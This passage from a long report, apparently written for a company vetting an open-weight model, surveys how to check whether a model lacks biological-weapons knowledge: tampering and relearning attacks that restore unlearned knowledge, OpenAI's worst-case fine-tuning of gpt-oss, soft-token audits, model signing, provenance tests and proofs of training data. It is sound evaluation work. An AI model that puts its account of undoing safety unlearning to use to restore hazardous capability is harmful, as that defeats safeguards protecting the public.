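A tester using only prompts would have concluded that the model with circuit breaking contained almost no knowledge of the subject, yet tampering restored nearly all of its score. Tamper Attack Resistance resisted tampering best, but it left the model barely able to write fluent text, so few buyers would want that model. Sixteen or fewer steps of fine-tuning were enough to undo the methods that kept the model useful. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood far more steps, although steps in the two studies aren't equivalent.

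Che and colleagues used biology text in some of their fine-tuning and separated training facts from test facts less carefully than Deeb and Roger did, so part of the recovery could be new learning. But new learning is unlikely to explain most of it, because Deeb and Roger's stricter test also found hidden knowledge after representation misdirection.

Tampering tests can also help a buyer who will never let anyone change the weights. Fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then tried its own prompt attacks, which it had kept from most of the team, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of the 65. A tampering test therefore gives a fairly cautious estimate of what a future user might extract with a new prompt. This evidence comes from a single family of models, and much larger models could behave differently.

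Developers tend to report more favourable results than outside testers do. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that found developers claiming resistance to thousands of steps or more, while tests by other teams found resistance to several hundred.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran its own tampering test on gpt-oss, fine-tuning the model to simulate an attacker. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, which covered biology and cybersecurity. It left out self-improvement, the third risk OpenAI tracks, because the model was not close to the company's threshold.

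The researchers made one version of the larger gpt-oss model that almost never refused, and others they also trained to do as well as possible in one of the two domains. They compared these with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its High level in both domains.

In biology, the tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's tests and lower on the others. It was generally the best of the open models, often by a small margin. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On four more tests that SecureBio helped run, the tuned model did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access.

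Extra training made little difference in cybersecurity. Neither o3 nor any version of gpt-oss completed a simulated network exercise without hints. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to open models' existing biology capabilities without substantially advancing them. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

The study also compared gpt-oss, for which OpenAI had cut biology data, with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability for which it had not. The researchers expected o4-mini to do better in biology once they had trained both models not to refuse, but it did not. Because o4-mini is not simply gpt-oss trained on unfiltered data, the comparison can't isolate the effect of the cut. Wallace and colleagues point out a possible advantage in this result. If removing biology text changed so little, an attacker may not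 gain much quickly by putting it back.

"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" does not test training gpt-oss on the documents the filter removed, though it acknowledges that this could improve the model further. For a buyer who wants to know how much protection the filter gives, this is the most important missing test. The paper also tests a near-final version of gpt-oss, not the exact file OpenAI released, so a buyer has to accept OpenAI's word that the two have similar abilities.

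The buyer must also trust that OpenAI trained the model as hard as it could. The company sensibly described its methods only in outline and kept the tuned weights private, so nobody outside can repeat the test exactly. OpenAI had a commercial interest in a reassuring result, but it did not give the rival open models the same extra training, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it otherwise would have.

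Even a buyer who accepts all of this learns only how gpt-oss compared with certain other models from mid-2025, not whether its weights lack hazardous knowledge.

### Skill, computing and sensitive data

Wallace and colleagues considered an attacker with strong technical skills, good training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. Very few buyers could match that. Deeb and Roger's test is far smaller, but it still takes more work than asking questions. The tester has to repeat the training with different settings, because a poorly chosen setting could make a model appear to lack hazardous knowledge it still has.

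If the laboratory company has downloaded a model with 8 billion parameters, one competent specialist with rented hardware could probably run a relearning test. Kimi K3 is already too large for many firms to run, and training a model normally takes several times as much memory as running it. Training only a small number of added weights saves memory, but a clean result from that kind of test is weaker evidence that the knowledge is absent.

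The data for a relearning test can be harder to obtain than the hardware. The test needs facts that the model supposedly lacks and the correct answers. WMDP's questions are a safe and lawful substitute, but they are only a proxy for hazardous knowledge. A more realistic test would need material that a laboratory company should not collect and that the law may restrict. OpenAI worked with specialists such as SecureBio and had biologists with doctorates write questions about protocols that can't be found online.

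If a test restores a model's hazardous knowledge, the tester then has a working copy with that knowledge, which someone must keep secure and delete afterwards. The licence may also forbid the test. Amazon's, for example, appears to forbid anything that circumvents Ergo's safeguards. Most buyers would do better to rely on an outside body that already has the staff, secure computers and legal permission.

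### When a test finds knowledge that was never there

Tests that use the weights can also produce false alarms. A language model first turns each token of a prompt into a long list of numbers. A tester with the weights can supply lists that correspond to no word and adjust them until the model produces a chosen text. Researchers call these lists soft tokens, and some have used them to argue that unlearned models still contain the removed material.

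Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this argument in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*. They trained a Llama 2 model on the fictitious authors and found that getting it to produce an answer about one of them took an average of 2.95 soft tokens. After unlearning with seven methods, the averages ranged from 3.06 to 3.40. But a Llama 2 model that had never seen the authors took 3.07, and none of the differences was statistically significant. An auditor therefore could not take the low figures after unlearning as evidence that it had failed.

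The researchers then used soft tokens to make models produce strings of random characters, which no model could have learned in training. One soft token was enough for a string of 150 characters, and ten were enough for more than 400.

A tester who uses soft tokens can put the whole answer into the prompt without noticing, as arithmetic like Feng and colleagues' shows. The strings used 94 different characters, or about 6.6 bits of information per character, so a 150-character string contains about 980 bits. A soft token in these models consists of 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each. That gives it room for 65,536 bits, more than sixty times what the string requires, while an ordinary token carries about 15 bits. Success therefore doesn't show whether the model had retained the answer.

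One of the tampering attacks by Che and colleagues also adjusted these lists of numbers. The researchers required each attack to work for any question, so that it would bring out a general ability instead of forcing particular answers. A buyer should ask whether a tester took this precaution.

A relearning test can also raise a false alarm if some of the test facts can be inferred from the training facts. Deeb and Roger found the original WMDP unsuitable because some of its questions rely on the same information and others test skills, so they used a reduced version. The best protection is to run the same training or attack on a model that certainly never learned the material, because the test is flawed if that model also seems to remember it.

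### Reading internal activity

Some tests look for traces of knowledge inside the model without training it, which makes them cheaper and avoids restoring anything dangerous. Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) propose one in *The Geometry of Ignorance*. They give the model a question *q* about a person or a story, then the same question with the identifying name taken out, *a*, and subtract one hidden state from the other:

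Δ = *h*(*q*) − *h*(*a*).

The remaining difference should mostly reflect what the model has learned about the name. Across many questions, these differences should point in similar directions if the model has learned about the subject, and in unrelated directions if it hasn't.

The researchers tried this on ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using questions about Harry Potter, whom the models had learned about, and about the fictitious authors, whom they could not have learned about. The measure separated the two subjects in every model. But this comparison is easy, because Harry Potter is one of the most famous characters in fiction and the authors don't exist. A buyer needs to distinguish a subject that a model never learned from one that it learned but doesn't reveal in its answers.

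The measure was harder to interpret when Peleg and colleagues applied it to unlearned models. More scatter was associated with less recovery when the tester put related examples in the prompt, but the correlation was moderate (about −0.5), and its direction depended on the attack method. A buyer therefore couldn't treat a high or low value on its own as a pass.

Peleg and colleagues say there is no ground truth for what a model knows, because training a reference model from scratch on data that excludes the subject costs too much. The public models from O'Brien and colleagues come fairly close to such a reference for hazardous biology, but Peleg and colleagues did not include them.

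*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) reports that models with more residual knowledge in their internal activity were also more vulnerable to attacks that recover it, across several families of models with up to 7 billion parameters. The paper recommends using these internal traces to flag insufficient unlearning, which is sensible because a warning sign doesn't have to be conclusive.

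Access to the weights doesn't always reveal more than a well-chosen prompt. *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of the correct answer a model reproduced. One model scored 0.79 before it unlearned facts about thirty famous people and 0.27 afterwards. Disturbing its internal activity raised the score to 0.54, more than any other method tested. But with a model that had unlearned Harry Potter, the same technique reached 0.65, while a prompt telling the model to be absolutely obedient reached 0.78.

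### Comparing a model before and after unlearning

In November 2026, Zhou, Zhu and Liu proposed in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* that unlearning be checked by comparing a model's internal computation before and after. To show that outputs are a poor basis for the decision, they built submissions that imitated an unlearned model's outputs but kept the original model's internal representations. Three existing output-based tests accepted about 97% of these fakes.

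Their alternative, Representation Unlearning Verification (RUV), runs the same inputs through both models and measures four kinds of change. It checks which units become active, how far the internal representation of each input moves, whether its nearest neighbours stay the same, and whether it still fits in with similar examples. Any update to a model could cause some such changes, so RUV also measures them on comparable records that the model was supposed to keep. For each kind of change it calculates

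*G* = mean score on *D_f* − mean score on the kept records,

where *D_f* is again the set to be forgotten. RUV then shuffles the labels "forgotten" and "kept" many times to see how large *G* becomes by luck. It accepts the claim only if at least two of the four changes stand out together.

RUV was right 98.9% of the time on requests to forget a whole class, such as every picture of one person, and 94.9% of the time on requests to forget particular records. It rejected more than 99% of the fakes. However, all of the experiments used image classifiers, and Zhou and colleagues leave generative models, including language models, to future work.

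Most buyers would lack the access it requires anyway. The checker must be able to run both models and read their internal activity, and must have the forgotten records and a sample of the kept ones, but doesn't need to see the weights or the training logs. The laboratory company has only the finished model. A developer that had unlearned weapons material would be very unlikely to send customers the documents and the earlier model that still contained the material. If the developer had filtered its data instead, there would be no earlier version to compare.

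RUV also verifies less than a buyer would want. It checks listed records or labelled classes, not an open-ended topic such as virology, which a model can learn from many documents that nobody has listed. When Zhou and colleagues calculate RUV's accuracy, they count accepting a model as correct whenever the provider ran an unlearning method, without testing whether the knowledge could come back. A method such as representation misdirection changes a model's internal activity on hazardous text, so it might well satisfy RUV, yet Che and colleagues recovered much of the hazardous knowledge from a model treated that way.

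RUV is also weak at detecting partial removal. When Zhou and colleagues retrained a model after removing only three quarters of the listed records from its training data, RUV still accepted the result 84% of the time for whole classes and 65% of the time for particular records.

### What a clean result supports

Suppose a specialist runs Deeb and Roger's test on the laboratory company's model, using WMDP questions, and the model still scores exactly 25% on the test group. Deeb and Roger based each result on 314 answers. With that many answers, the 95% margin of error is nearly 5 percentage points, so the model could know about 6% of the facts.

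A larger doubt is whether the training would have revealed hidden knowledge at all. Deeb and Roger warn that a model could hide each fact in a different place, so that uncovering some would not uncover the rest. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports a similar result from a small experiment. After the researchers edited a model to stop it from outputting a secret, fifty steps of training on other material never raised the probability of the secret above 0.3%. Yet a probe, a simple program that reads the model's internal activity, still identified the secret perfectly, and one step of training on the secret itself brought it back.

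Probes can also miss knowledge. Deeb and Roger note that probes have found little in models treated with representation misdirection, although people have extracted the knowledge from such models with prompts. Xue and colleagues cite work in which a model passed one unlearning test and failed another. A buyer should therefore give more weight to clean results from several kinds of test than to repeated clean results from one.

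Relearning tests also apply only to facts that a tester can separate from one another. Deeb and Roger say that their method doesn't cover skills such as programming, because practising part of a skill improves the rest. The method could not have checked Moonshot's claim about hacking, since training the model on some hacking tasks would probably have taught it how to do others.

Within these limits, a clean result is quite informative. All three unlearning methods that Deeb and Roger tried failed their test on knowledge from pretraining. If the laboratory company's model passes, its developer probably used something more effective, such as filtering the training data, unless the model was too weak at science to learn the material.

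The company could then tell its board that specialists had retrained this model file on related facts and that the model still answered the remaining questions no better than chance. The company could not claim, however, that the model contains no knowledge of biological weapons.

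## What signed records of origin establish

The specialist's clean test result applies to the file the specialist examined, which may not be the file that the developer released and described in its sentence about biological weapons. The laboratory company got its copy from a hub, where someone could have altered or replaced it. A digital signature lets the company check that it has the released file. Developers can also sign statements about how they made a model, such as that they filtered its training data, but a signature adds much less to such a statement.

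### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, its hash. SHA-256, a common choice for models, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always has the same hash, but changing one bit of a three-terabyte model completely changes its hash. No practical way to make another file that matches a given hash is publicly known, and trial and error would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts.

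A hash on a website doesn't protect anyone if an attacker can replace both the model and the hash. The signer therefore creates two mathematically linked keys, a private one that it keeps secret and a public one that it publishes. It uses the private key to calculate a signature from the hash. Anyone can use the public key to check that the signature matches the hash, but only the holder of the private key can produce a new signature.

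Buyers also need to know who owns the signing key. Traditionally, a certificate from an organisation that both sides trust links the key to a name. An attacker who steals a long-lived key can sign malicious files with it. Sigstore, an open-source project, therefore issues certificates that expire within minutes and ties them to a login such as a work email address. It also keeps a public log, where developers can look for signatures they didn't make. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced version 1.0 of a tool that applies this method to AI models.

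### From the developer to the buyer

A released model is usually a folder with several large weight files, a configuration file and a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. The developer's signing program hashes each file, writes the names and hashes into a list called the manifest, and signs it. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends one signature for the whole folder, because separate signatures would complicate checking and let the files become mismatched.

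The laboratory company downloads the folder and the signature. It decides whether it trusts the signer, checks the signature on the manifest, then hashes the files on its own disk and compares the hashes with those in the manifest. If any hash differs, verification fails. CoSAI suggests checking again just before loading the model into memory, in case someone has altered the files since the download.

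If everything matches, the company has the files the signer signed and no longer has to trust the hub. It can also use the hashes to confirm that an outside specialist tested the same model its employees will use.

A match doesn't show who trained the model. NVIDIA, for example, signs models just before it publishes them in its NGC catalogue. The sample page in NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* is for Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. A buyer who checks NVIDIA's signature learns which file NVIDIA published, but has to trust NVIDIA about what happened to it between leaving Meta and entering the catalogue. Even when the developer signs the model, an insider could tamper with it between training and publication if the signing comes late. CoSAI therefore wants developers to sign as early as possible. Google (2025) points out that signing during training protects later users only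 if nobody has compromised the training infrastructure.

Many buyers run a compressed copy of a model to save memory. Compression changes the weights, so the original signature no longer matches the copy. Whoever made the copy has to sign it, and the buyer has to decide whether to trust them as well.

### Signing a claim about the data

CoSAI distinguishes three kinds of signed claim. An integrity claim gives a model's hash, a provenance claim describes the process and inputs that produced the model, and a property claim gives some other fact about it, such as a test score. Each comes with the words "as attested by identity A". A developer's statement that it kept weapons material out of the training data could be a provenance claim or a property claim.

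A signature on a record of origin proves only that the signer made the statement. If a developer signed a false account of its data, the buyer's software would still report that verification had succeeded. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) gives a comparable example from trusted computing: a system can guarantee that a program took a weather report from a particular website, but not that the report was right.

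CoSAI accepts that a signed claim can be false. Under its approach, buyers choose which signers to trust, and they trust a signer less in future if a claim turns out to be false. CoSAI also writes that consumers can believe the information if the signature is valid. That works for a buyer who already considers the developer honest and competent, but it doesn't help a buyer who is trying to find out whether the developer is. Buyers will also only reduce their trust if someone discovers that the claim is false.

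Signing improves on an ordinary model card, which the uploader can quietly rewrite. If a developer includes the card in the signed manifest, it can't later change the text without breaking the signature, or easily deny having written it. Other parties can also sign claims about a model. If a testing laboratory signed its results together with the model's hash, a buyer could be sure that the results were for the file it had.

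### Published schemes and their use

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published its model-signing format in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signature file that contains the list of hashes, the signature and an optional section for annotations. The software did not yet support annotations, and the working group planned to add details such as the sources of training data. At launch, therefore, the format had no dedicated field for filtering, although a developer could describe its filter in a document and sign that along with the weights.

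NVIDIA has signed every model it has published in NGC since March 2025 and says it is the first major hub to do so. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) also names Google's Kaggle as a hub that works with the format. Sigstore's signing software, *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), was still labeled "alpha" when it was released that October.

A bill of materials covers more than a signature does. A software bill of materials lists a program's components, their versions and their licences. An AI bill of materials adds the datasets, base model and training settings, in machine-readable form. The two main standards are SPDX and CycloneDX. SPDX 3.0 has a free-text field for how the developer preprocessed a dataset, and CycloneDX has a model card section that can list datasets and limitations. A developer could use either to describe a hazard filter in as much or as little detail as it liked.

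Few developers supply much information for these fields. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used a program to generate a CycloneDX bill for each of the 97,940 models on Hugging Face with more than 100 downloads, based on the information in the model's repository. Every bill had the fields that the format requires, such as the model's name, but the fields specific to AI, including limitations and responsible use, were often sparse or empty. In *AIBoMGen*, Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) report that adoption of the AI versions of both standards remains limited, which they attribute to a lack of mature tools and the work of keeping bills up to date.

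Datasets have their own standards. The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, has published one that records a dataset's source, provenance and permitted uses. Croissant, from the industry consortium MLCommons, describes datasets in a machine-readable form, and an extension has a field for preprocessing. Hugging Face and Kaggle support Croissant. But like datasheets, these records are little help to a buyer who gets only the model. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a study of 159,000 models on Hugging Face in which training datasets were disclosed for only 14%.

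### Records made during training

Vandendriessche and colleagues designed a system to produce a bill of materials that doesn't depend on the developer's honesty. A neutral platform trains the model. The developer uploads the data, settings and any base model but can't run its own code on the platform, which hashes all inputs and outputs and signs the result. A developer therefore can't train on one dataset and list another. This design limits flexibility. The prototype handles only simple classification and regression models, and the team doesn't consider it ready for real use. A buyer would learn exactly which file was used in training, but someone would still need to read that file to know whether it covered virology.

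Another kind of record is a log of every change to a model. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AuditableLLM*, link the entries in a hash chain. If *e_t* is the record of update *t* and *H* is the hash function, each new hash is

*h_t* = *H*(*h_(t−1)*, *e_t*).

In a hash-chained training log, altering an old entry changes its hash and every later one. In tests that trained small sets of weights added to Llama models, logging took 3.4 milliseconds per training step and slowed training by 5.7%. The log can cover unlearning as well as training, so it could prove that an unlearning step was recorded, but not that the step removed anything. A data filter runs before training and doesn't update the model, so it would appear in the log only if the developer chose to record it.

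Li and colleagues assume that everyone involved follows the procedure, even if some are curious about private data. A buyer who doubts the developer has little reason to assume this. A dishonest developer could enter false records from the start, or rewrite the whole chain later unless an outsider had kept a copy of its latest hash.

In an Internet-Draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif proposes joining such records into one signed chain from the training data to each answer the model gives. According to the draft, SPDX and CycloneDX describe a model's lineage without cryptographically checking it.

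### Why a developer may not know its model's origins

A developer can keep an honest record of everything it did and still not know what the models it built on had learned. Those models don't remain separate parts with their own version numbers, as the packages listed by a software build system do. Fine-tuning adjusts the base model's weights, and merging combines the weights of several models into one set. Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher.

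A signed record may cover very little of a model's training. Moonshot could sign a full account of the security data it left out of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but that account wouldn't cover the pretraining of Kimi K3, and another company that fine-tuned K3 could not supply a record of that pretraining.

The record often doesn't even name the base model. Hugging Face has a field for it, but filling it in is optional and nobody verifies the entry. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites earlier research that found no documented parent for more than 60% of the models there.

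Distillation is even harder to trace, because the student model gets only text from its teacher. Some developers disclose it. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) mentions the open model OLMo 2, whose fine-tuning data included responses from OpenAI's GPT-4o. But OpenAI and Anthropic forbid using their models' outputs to train competing models, so a developer that did this has a reason to leave it out of any record it signs.

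On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). According to Reuters, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. Sharif's draft lists a case from February 2026 in which three AI laboratories used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with a leading model.

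The officials have a point, since distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but a buyer still needs to know where a model's knowledge came from. If Moonshot did train on an American model's answers, it could have filtered them for hazardous content like any other text, but neither Moonshot nor anyone relying on its records could have known which documents the American model had learned from.

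### Testing whether one model comes from another

When a record omits the model that another was derived from, researchers can sometimes identify it by examining the derived model itself. In July 2025, an anonymous group reported that a pattern in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro had a correlation of 0.927 with the same pattern in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Unrelated models typically score between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied that its model derived from Alibaba's. The analysis later disappeared from the internet, and according to Bin Adil and Aamir, no neutral party could repeat it.

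The modelDNA tool is designed to let anyone check which base model another model was derived from. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so a sample of them is enough to recognise the parent. The tool reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a 7-billion-parameter model, about 2% of the file at most, and compares them with 37 known base models. This takes about two minutes on an ordinary computer. One of its measures is close to 1 when two sets of weights point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. A heavily compressed copy of Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

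Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, also look for looser relationships. For each block of weights *W* they calculate

*t*(*W*) = √(Σ *σ_i*²),

where the *σ_i* are the singular values, which measure how strongly the block stretches its input in different directions. They then compare how *t* rises and falls through the layers of two models. Models from the same series, which share a design and a training process but differ in size, follow similar curves. Earlier tests often confused such pairs with unrelated models.

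*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test of whether one model was derived from another, which a customer can run by only querying the models. The tester gives both models the same random sentence openings and counts how often they produce the same next token. The test reports a match if the suspected parent agrees with the child significantly more often than each of a set of unrelated models does.

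None of these methods was built to detect distillation, and weight comparisons can't, because a student doesn't share its teacher's weights. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, instead compare the student with an earlier version of itself. For an answer *y* from a possible teacher, they calculate

*f* = *ℓ_R*(*y*) − *ℓ_S*(*y*),

where *ℓ* is the average loss per token, *S* the student and *R* the earlier version. The likeliest teacher is the one whose answers have become most predictable between the two. Jang and colleagues' method, SCOUT, needs no earlier version. It replaces the words in each model's answers with their parts of speech and looks for a teacher whose habitual sentence patterns reappear in the student.

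| Test | Relationship | Access needed | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin Adil and Aamir | Fine-tuning, merging | Part of the weights | Right parent for 13 of 13 models; no false alarms in 107 comparisons |
| Chen and colleagues | Same base, same series or unrelated | Weights | Clearer separation than earlier tests on over 110 pairs |
| Nikolić and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Questions and answers | 90–95% of reported matches correct; 80–90% of real ones found |
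| Rawat and colleagues | Distillation | Token probabilities for the model and an earlier version | Right teacher for 7 of 7 public models |
| Jang and colleagues | Distillation, even after further training | Answers only | Right teacher for 12 of 12 public models |

The perfect scores come from small samples. If the cases were independent, the formula for a run without errors gives an upper limit of 21% on the miss rate after 13 successes, and of 2.8% on the false-alarm rate after 107 comparisons without a false alarm. The distillation results cover only one teacher, DeepSeek-R1, which was used for all seven models in one study and all twelve in the other.

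Rawat and colleagues' method also performed much worse under more realistic conditions. It never found the right teacher when they hid R1's reasoning and used only its final answers, which are all that some closed models show. Deciding whether any of the candidates was the teacher was harder than picking the most likely one. The method decided this correctly for 83% of new students whose teachers had been used to set the threshold, but for only 61%, compared with 50% for guessing, when the teachers had not been used to set it.

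The same method gave hints of a longer chain of teachers. It ranked DeepSeek-R1 as the most likely teacher of Alibaba's QwQ-32B, and OpenAI's o1 and an earlier preview of QwQ among the most likely teachers of R1. Rawat and colleagues treat these findings as preliminary because the candidates may have learned from one another. If the findings are right, a full account of QwQ-32B's origins would need records from at least three companies.

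Merged models are easier to take apart. Bin Adil and Aamir treat the sampled weights *y* of a merged model as a weighted sum of its parents' weights *x_i*, with shares that add up to 1. The parents usually come from one base and look almost identical, which would make the shares impossible to tell apart. Subtracting the base *x*₀ leaves only what each parent learned later:

*y* − *x*₀ ≈ Σ *β_i*(*x_i* − *x*₀).

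These differences are usually distinct enough to recover each parent's share *β_i*. For one model whose maker had published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, the method estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. The method works only if the tester has the right list of candidate parents.

Every test that identifies a model's parent or teacher has to select from a list of candidates, and a determined developer can hide the relationship. Nikolić and colleagues did not test against deliberate evasion, and Bin Adil and Aamir warn that published attacks have defeated fingerprints once thought robust. Jang and colleagues found that further fine-tuning can erase the signs of an earlier teacher, so a failure to detect distillation doesn't show that none took place.

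A scan of the weights is still worth running for the laboratory company because it takes few resources. If the developer says it filtered the pretraining data and the scan identifies the model as a fine-tuned version of another developer's model, the company should ask whose pretraining data the developer meant. If the scan finds no parent, the developer may have trained the model from scratch, or the parent may not be among the 37 in the database.

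## How a developer can commit to a training run and prove its data

A signed record of origin ties a developer to a statement, and a scan of the weights can reveal which model the developer started from, but neither identifies the documents the model trained on. To show that, the developer has to supply evidence from the training run itself, such as which data it used at each step and how the weights changed. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this. They began studying the training process because the finished weights may not reveal which data produced them.

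### Why the weights are not enough

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, based their argument on how a model learns. A training program usually adjusts the weights for a small batch of examples at a time. If *w_t* stands for the weights after step *t*, a typical update is

*w_(t+1)* = *w_t* − *η* · (1/*b*) Σ *g_i*,

where *b* is the number of examples in the batch and *η* sets the size of the step. The gradient *g_i* measures how a change in each weight would change the loss on example *i*.

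A batch affects the weights only through its average gradient. Two batches with no example in common can have almost the same average gradient, and so produce almost the same model. Thudi and colleagues call replacing one batch with another in this way "forging", and they found such replacements for standard models and datasets.

In one analogy, training is like building a Lego castle with bricks borrowed from friends. If one friend asks for a brick back and another has lent an identical one, the builder can return the spare and leave the castle as it is. Nobody can tell whose brick is in the castle by inspecting it.

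If the same weights can arise with or without a document, comparing an unlearned model with a retrained one can't prove that the document did not contribute to the weights. A training log isn't enough either, because the developer holds the whole log and could replace the entries that mention the document. Thudi and colleagues conclude that the only auditable unlearning claim a developer can make is that it ran a particular algorithm designed for outside scrutiny.

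*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) found this kind of forgery much less convincing in practice. Current methods find replacement batches whose gradients differ enough from the originals that a verifier can easily detect the forgery. But the verifier needs access to the training steps, which supports Thudi and colleagues' view that somebody has to examine the training process.

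This argument matters less for hazardous knowledge than for personal data. Someone who asks a company to delete their data may object to any use of it, whatever the effect on the model. But two models with identical weights are equally dangerous, whichever documents the developer used to train them. The laboratory company still cares about the training run because its tests can't rule out knowledge that they failed to bring out. Good evidence that the material never entered the run would make a low test score much more convincing.

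### Saving checkpoints and re-running parts of the training

In proof-of-learning, the developer keeps enough records for someone else to repeat parts of the training. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) designed it in *Proof-of-Learning* to settle disputes over who owns a model and to check training done on other people's computers.

During training, the developer saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, every *k* steps. It also records the training settings, which examples it used at each step, and a hash of those examples. It then encrypts the record so that only the verifier can read it, and signs it.

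The verifier first checks the starting weights. If the developer says they were random, a statistical test shows whether they follow the distribution the developer named. The verifier then loads a checkpoint, repeats the next *k* steps with the recorded data, and compares the result *W′* with the next saved checkpoint *W*. Different hardware gives slightly different results, so the verifier accepts the stretch if

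*d*(*W′*, *W*) ≤ *δ*,

where *d* measures the distance between two sets of weights and *δ* is the tolerance. To limit the cost, the verifier repeats only the stretches with the largest changes in weights, where Jia and colleagues expect faked records to be easiest to detect.

A developer can keep its data private until the verifier asks for it, and then has to reveal only the examples used in the stretches of training the verifier chose. The hashes in the record prevent the developer from inventing suitable data later. If a run of 100,000 steps went through the data once and the verifier repeated ten stretches of 100 steps, the verifier would see 1% of the data and have no direct view of the rest.

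Developers often start training from an existing model instead of random weights. In that case, Jia and colleagues require a chain of trust, in which each earlier model has its own proof. A proof for Kimi K3.1 Pro would therefore have to include one for Kimi K3, whose pretraining data Moonshot has not disclosed. Storage could also become a problem, because a thousand checkpoints of K3 at three terabytes each would take up three petabytes.

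Jia and colleagues argue that working backwards from a finished model to a believable training record takes at least as much computing as training the model. This makes forgery unattractive to someone who has stolen a model and wants to claim it, but it is less reassuring about a developer that trained the model itself and wants to hide some of the data. Later researchers also found vulnerabilities in the original scheme.

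Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023), in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, considered using proof-of-learning for a purpose much closer to the buyer's. They proposed a public trust that would license training data. To check that developers had used the trust's data, they suggested planting secret phrases in it and testing whether the model had learned them. To check that developers had used nothing else, they chose proof-of-learning, but acknowledged that no method of selecting which training steps to repeat had a formal security guarantee.

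The trust would also have to check that the developer deployed the same model it had trained. Chan and colleagues saw little hope of this if only the developer had the final weights. The check is much easier with an open-weight model, because the buyer can hash its own copy and compare the result with the hash in the proof.

### Proof of training data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, defined a stricter goal. A proof of training data is a protocol by which a developer convinces a verifier which data produced a given set of weights. Suppose the developer trained on *D\** and obtained the weights *W\**. The protocol is valid if it meets two conditions:

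- If the developer truthfully reports *D\**, the verifier accepts with probability at least 1 − *δ*₁.
- If the developer reports a different dataset *D*, the verifier rejects with probability at least 1 − *δ*₂, whatever feasible computation the developer has used to support the lie.

Both *δ*₁ and *δ*₂ must be much smaller than one half. Unlike proof-of-learning, the second condition also covers a developer that uses more computing for the deception than for training. Choi and colleagues offer practical tests that catch many false reports, but they don't claim to have met this definition. They invite others to look for new attacks and defences.

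The developer gives the verifier its data, code, settings and checkpoints. The verifier could repeat the entire training run, but a government that did this for every model would need as much computing as all the developers combined. The verifier's tests therefore have to use far less computing than the training.

One safeguard makes the order of the training data depend on the data itself. The developer hashes every document *d*₁ to *d_a*, joins the hashes together with a random number *s*_rand of its own choosing, and hashes the result to get a seed:

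*s* = *H*(*H*(*d*₁) ∘ *H*(*d*₂) ∘ … ∘ *H*(*d_a*) ∘ *s*_rand),

where ∘ means joining end to end. Public random-number generators then turn the seed into the starting weights and the order in which the model sees the documents.

Suppose three documents have the made-up short hashes 3a, 91 and c7. Together with the random number, these hashes might give the seed 5e and the document order 2, 3, 1. If the developer changes one comma in the third document, its hash might become 08. The seed then also changes, perhaps to b4, which gives new starting weights and perhaps the order 3, 1, 2.

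Three documents have six possible orders, so the order would stay the same by chance about one time in six. The developer could also try different random numbers until it got the order it wanted. The random number has 32 bits, which allows about 4.3 billion values, while thirteen documents have 6.2 billion possible orders. With millions of documents, a developer could not realistically find a second dataset that leads to the same order.

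The developer must therefore choose its data before it knows what the weights will be at any later step, so it cannot design data that pushes the weights in a chosen direction. According to Choi and colleagues, this also rules out the forged transcripts that other researchers had demonstrated on small networks.

The verifier still has to check that the training followed this order. Choi and colleagues found that a model is temporarily better at predicting text it has just trained on. They measure this for a piece of text *d* and a checkpoint *W* as

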